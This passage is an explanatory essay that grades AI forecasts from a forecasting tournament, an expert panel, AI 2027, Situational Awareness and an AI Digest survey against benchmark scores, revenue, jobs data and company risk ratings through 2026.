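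All four questions depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who got that right would probably do well on all of them. Treated as a single question, they favour the experts by only about three to one, compared with about 65 to one if they were independent.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The experts' advantage on AI was partly offset by their larger errors on climate technology. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 320,000 tonnes, but the total was about 10,000.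 In both fields the experts expected more from new technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the extended trend. Participants did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked near the third percentile of the tournament.

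Accuracy on these questions was not associated with any particular view of long-term risk. The institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various dangers by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. But most of the 38 questions were not about AI, so this test could have missed a link between accuracy about AI and worry about it. The experts were both more accurate about AI and more worried about it, but that compares only two groups on what is almost a single question.

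### The expert panel's early misses

AI progress has already exceeded some of the 2030 forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which began in June 2025. One concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the panel, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

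Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update to the benchmark, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If the answer on file is wrong, a correct solution counts as a failure, so scores from before and after the update are not strictly comparable. The corrections cannot fully explain why the forecasts were too low, though. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast only 32% for the end of 2026, and AI passed that score a year early on the uncorrected version.

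The panel's forecast for time horizons became outdated even sooner. Experts and superforecasters both gave median forecasts of about three and a half hours for the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that METR had already measured just over three hours before the survey closed. By November, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about a working week. With β equal to 1 in METR's formula, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of ten hours, so the year-end figure will probably be well above both medians. Todd's forecast of six hours may also be too low.

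Experts underestimated progress on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, perhaps by more than it first seemed. The median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a score of 33% soon after its survey, but Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. The size of the error is uncertain because the problem sets are small and change over time.

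Progress in mathematics surprised forecasters even more. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

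If the solution holds up, the panel's score on that question will overstate how well it anticipated the result. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially, by 2040. That forecast would get a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better and a 50% forecast gets 0.25. But someone who spread the 60% evenly over 15 years would have given the first year about 4%. The question did not ask for a date, so the score would not reflect how much the timing surprised the experts.

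Superforecasters have not always predicted the slowest AI progress. On ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human forecasters, superforecasters expected AI to win sooner than the other groups did. Their median forecast was 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* has since found that the best systems are roughly level with superforecasters but not clearly ahead, so the 2028 forecast could still be right, or a little too late.

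### How closely has *AI 2027* matched events?

Scenario writers can check their work by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story. In February, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places 20 months after publication would take 31 months. The scenario's one-year progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

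The average combines predictions that did very differently:

| Measure | Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

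The clearest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified. The best score was 72% at the time of the prediction, and it rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, although the authors doubted that any company had done a training run much larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The speed-up of AI research also fell behind, mainly because the authors decided they had overestimated it at the start.

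The accuracy of AI 2027's time-horizon forecast depends on which curve is used for comparison. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the AI 2027 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. But the originally published graph contained an error and showed a faster curve, and the horizon grew at only 0.66 times that pace.

The way the authors combined their predictions mattered about as much. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, while averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%. A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose the seven predictions about computing power are on schedule, and four other categories with two predictions each are all at 55%. Then

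average by prediction = (7 × 100% + 8 × 55%) / 15 = 76%

average by category = (100% + 4 × 55%) / 5 = 64%

The group preferred the average by category, which gave them the less flattering result. Their reason was sensible, since they are mainly unsure how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, not how much computing power there will be.

Still, the same people wrote the predictions, chose how to measure them and judged the outcome, and some of their judgments were generous. One prediction was that companies would update their models "frequently". The AI Futures Project counted this as correct because releases had become more frequent, but a reader had taken it to mean retraining every day or week and thought it deserved a B at most. The group also found most of its qualitative predictions on pace, including that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but be unreliable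 in practice. It conceded that some of these had been easy. One described how companies train AI to follow a written list of rules, which they were already doing when the scenario came out.

By August 2026, the group's estimate of the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from a change in the list of predictions, since the group had dropped those for benchmarks in mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and for computing power in late 2025. The largest error in August was about public attention to AI, which had not grown as predicted on the group's survey measure. A reader pointed out that AI can advance just as fast whether or not the public notices, and the group agreed that it perhaps should have left this measure out, which would have raised the estimated pace. China had also not brought its AI companies together in a national project,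 as it does in the scenario by mid-2026.

All these grades cover the part of the story that mostly extends existing trends. The story's boldest claim is that AI will make algorithmic progress ten times as fast by June 2027 and 50 times as fast by September. A good match up to mid-2026 only weakly supports this claim, because a forecaster who expected the same trends to continue without such acceleration would have matched events about as well.

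### *Situational Awareness* after two years

Aschenbrenner's essays contain fewer exact predictions than *AI 2027*, so grading them takes more interpretation. In mid-2026, two years after publication, one grader assessed eight of the main claims and found three on track, one wrong, two still open and two too early to judge.

The three forecasts on track were that AI would outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, that effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, and that investment in AI would soar. Investment had exceeded Aschenbrenner's expectations. The evidence on effective compute was a 2025 audit by Nathan Delisle, which found the predicted pace roughly right, although individual models were above or below the trend by up to a factor of about three.

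The wrong claim was that open-source AI would fade while secret algorithms gave American companies a lasting lead. The best Chinese models that anyone can download were only three to six months behind the leading American ones, and much cheaper. One critic replied that the very best models are still proprietary and that investors clearly expect them to stay ahead. The grader agreed that this was fair but kept the verdict, because Aschenbrenner's case for guarding algorithms as state secrets assumes that rivals could not catch up within months. Of the two open claims, the more important is that AGI will arrive by 2027. The other is that the American government will start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

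Grades like these can go out of date within weeks. The grader thought AI revenue was well behind Aschenbrenner's rough figure of $100 billion a year, based on spring reports of about $45 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. By Todd's count, their combined revenue reached $100 billion in July.

### Forecasts by people who expected AGI soon

The forecasters in the 2025 AI Digest survey had unusually early dates and high estimates of risk. Half of the 421 respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as human extinction. Most had come to the survey through social media or a newsletter about AI. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

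| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
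| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey respondents' forecasts were almost exactly right on two of the benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. These results cast some doubt on Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI, at least for benchmark scores over a single year. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did slightly better than the rest, though the difference could be due to chance, so the results don't show that people who expect AGI sooner are better forecasters.

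The Cybench forecasts were off partly because respondents ignored the trend. In the written reasons that Epoch AI read, some respondents said the tasks looked hard but did not extrapolate from past scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because those scores might attract scrutiny.

Extrapolating from past growth underestimated revenue. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple each year, starting from a figure that was already several months old. Tripling the up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. Simple extrapolation works well until the growth rate changes, and much of the disagreement about AI is over whether and when that will happen.

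### Were company leaders right after all?

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and they were only slightly so. Todd thinks anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

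The AI Forecast Ledger gives company leaders a much worse record, with several of their predictions for 2025 among its four misses. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because the Ledger counts a prediction as wrong if it has not come true by its deadline, while Todd asks how late it was. A prediction for 2025 that comes true in 2026 is a complete miss in the Ledger but a small error for Todd. A deadline matters much more to someone deciding whether to change careers this year than to a government planning for the next decade.

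Both assessments depend on which predictions someone chose to include, and the Ledger covers prominent ones. The only one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the tournament's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Three of the four misses were predictions about AI at work, namely that it would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, and join the workforce as agents.

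A forecaster's measured accuracy also depends on how the grader treats partial success. The State of AI Report (2026) recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses among its ten predictions from the year before. That is a success rate of 20% if partial hits don't count and 70% if they do.

Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he judged his own forecasts too slow as well. Three of his five formal forecasts on the panel fell within the range he had given, and the other two were far too low. He blames the misses on two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going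 from 10% to 20%, so a test on which AI scores only a few percent can be much closer to solved than it looks. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts became more accurate.

### Revenue, jobs and danger

Forecasts of AI's commercial success have been too low, even those made by enthusiasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July. In *AI 2027*, the largest company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, whereas Anthropic's actual figure that month was about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

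High revenue can still mean a small effect on the economy. American output is more than $30 trillion a year, so $100 billion in revenue equals about 0.3% of it, and some of that revenue comes from abroad. Two more years of growth at 2025's rate would bring revenue to about $2.3 trillion, which would show clearly in the national accounts. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment by now. This is only weak evidence of whose long-run view is better, because people who expect explosive growth in the 2030s also expected an ordinary 2026.

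Panellists also seem to have underestimated the use of AI at work, but they may have overestimated how fast it would grow. According to Todd, most of them expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The survey had shown them a historical figure of 2%, so they were in effect predicting that use would double. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* says a later version of the underlying research replaced the 2% with a range whose midpoint is 4.1%. If the 5.7% is on the same basis as the corrected figure, use grew by only about 40%, from a higher starting point than the panellists were given.

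Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated how quickly public concern would grow. In 2024, about 0.4% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The median respondent expected that share to rise fivefold within a year, but it rose by about half. Some of the highest forecasters had expected job losses and safety worries to attract much more attention. Epoch AI considers this a common mistake among technologists, who tend to overestimate how much their subject matters to other people.

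The same respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for its models during 2025:

| Kind of risk | Change | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Acting without human control | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |

The average penalty for these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than for answering 50% each time. Many respondents doubted that AI could invent a truly new weapon, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But these respondents overlooked the other way to reach the high level, which was to give meaningful help to someone with basic training. Even here, the outcome was a company's judgment of what its models could do, so it is better evidence of capability than of harm. An accurate forecast of these levels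 would not show who is right about the chance of an attack, which also depends on how many people want to carry one out and how well others can stop them.

The next large set of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the experts will have given the correct answer nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, but if he has not, the superforecasters will have given it only slightly more than the experts, 99% against 91%.
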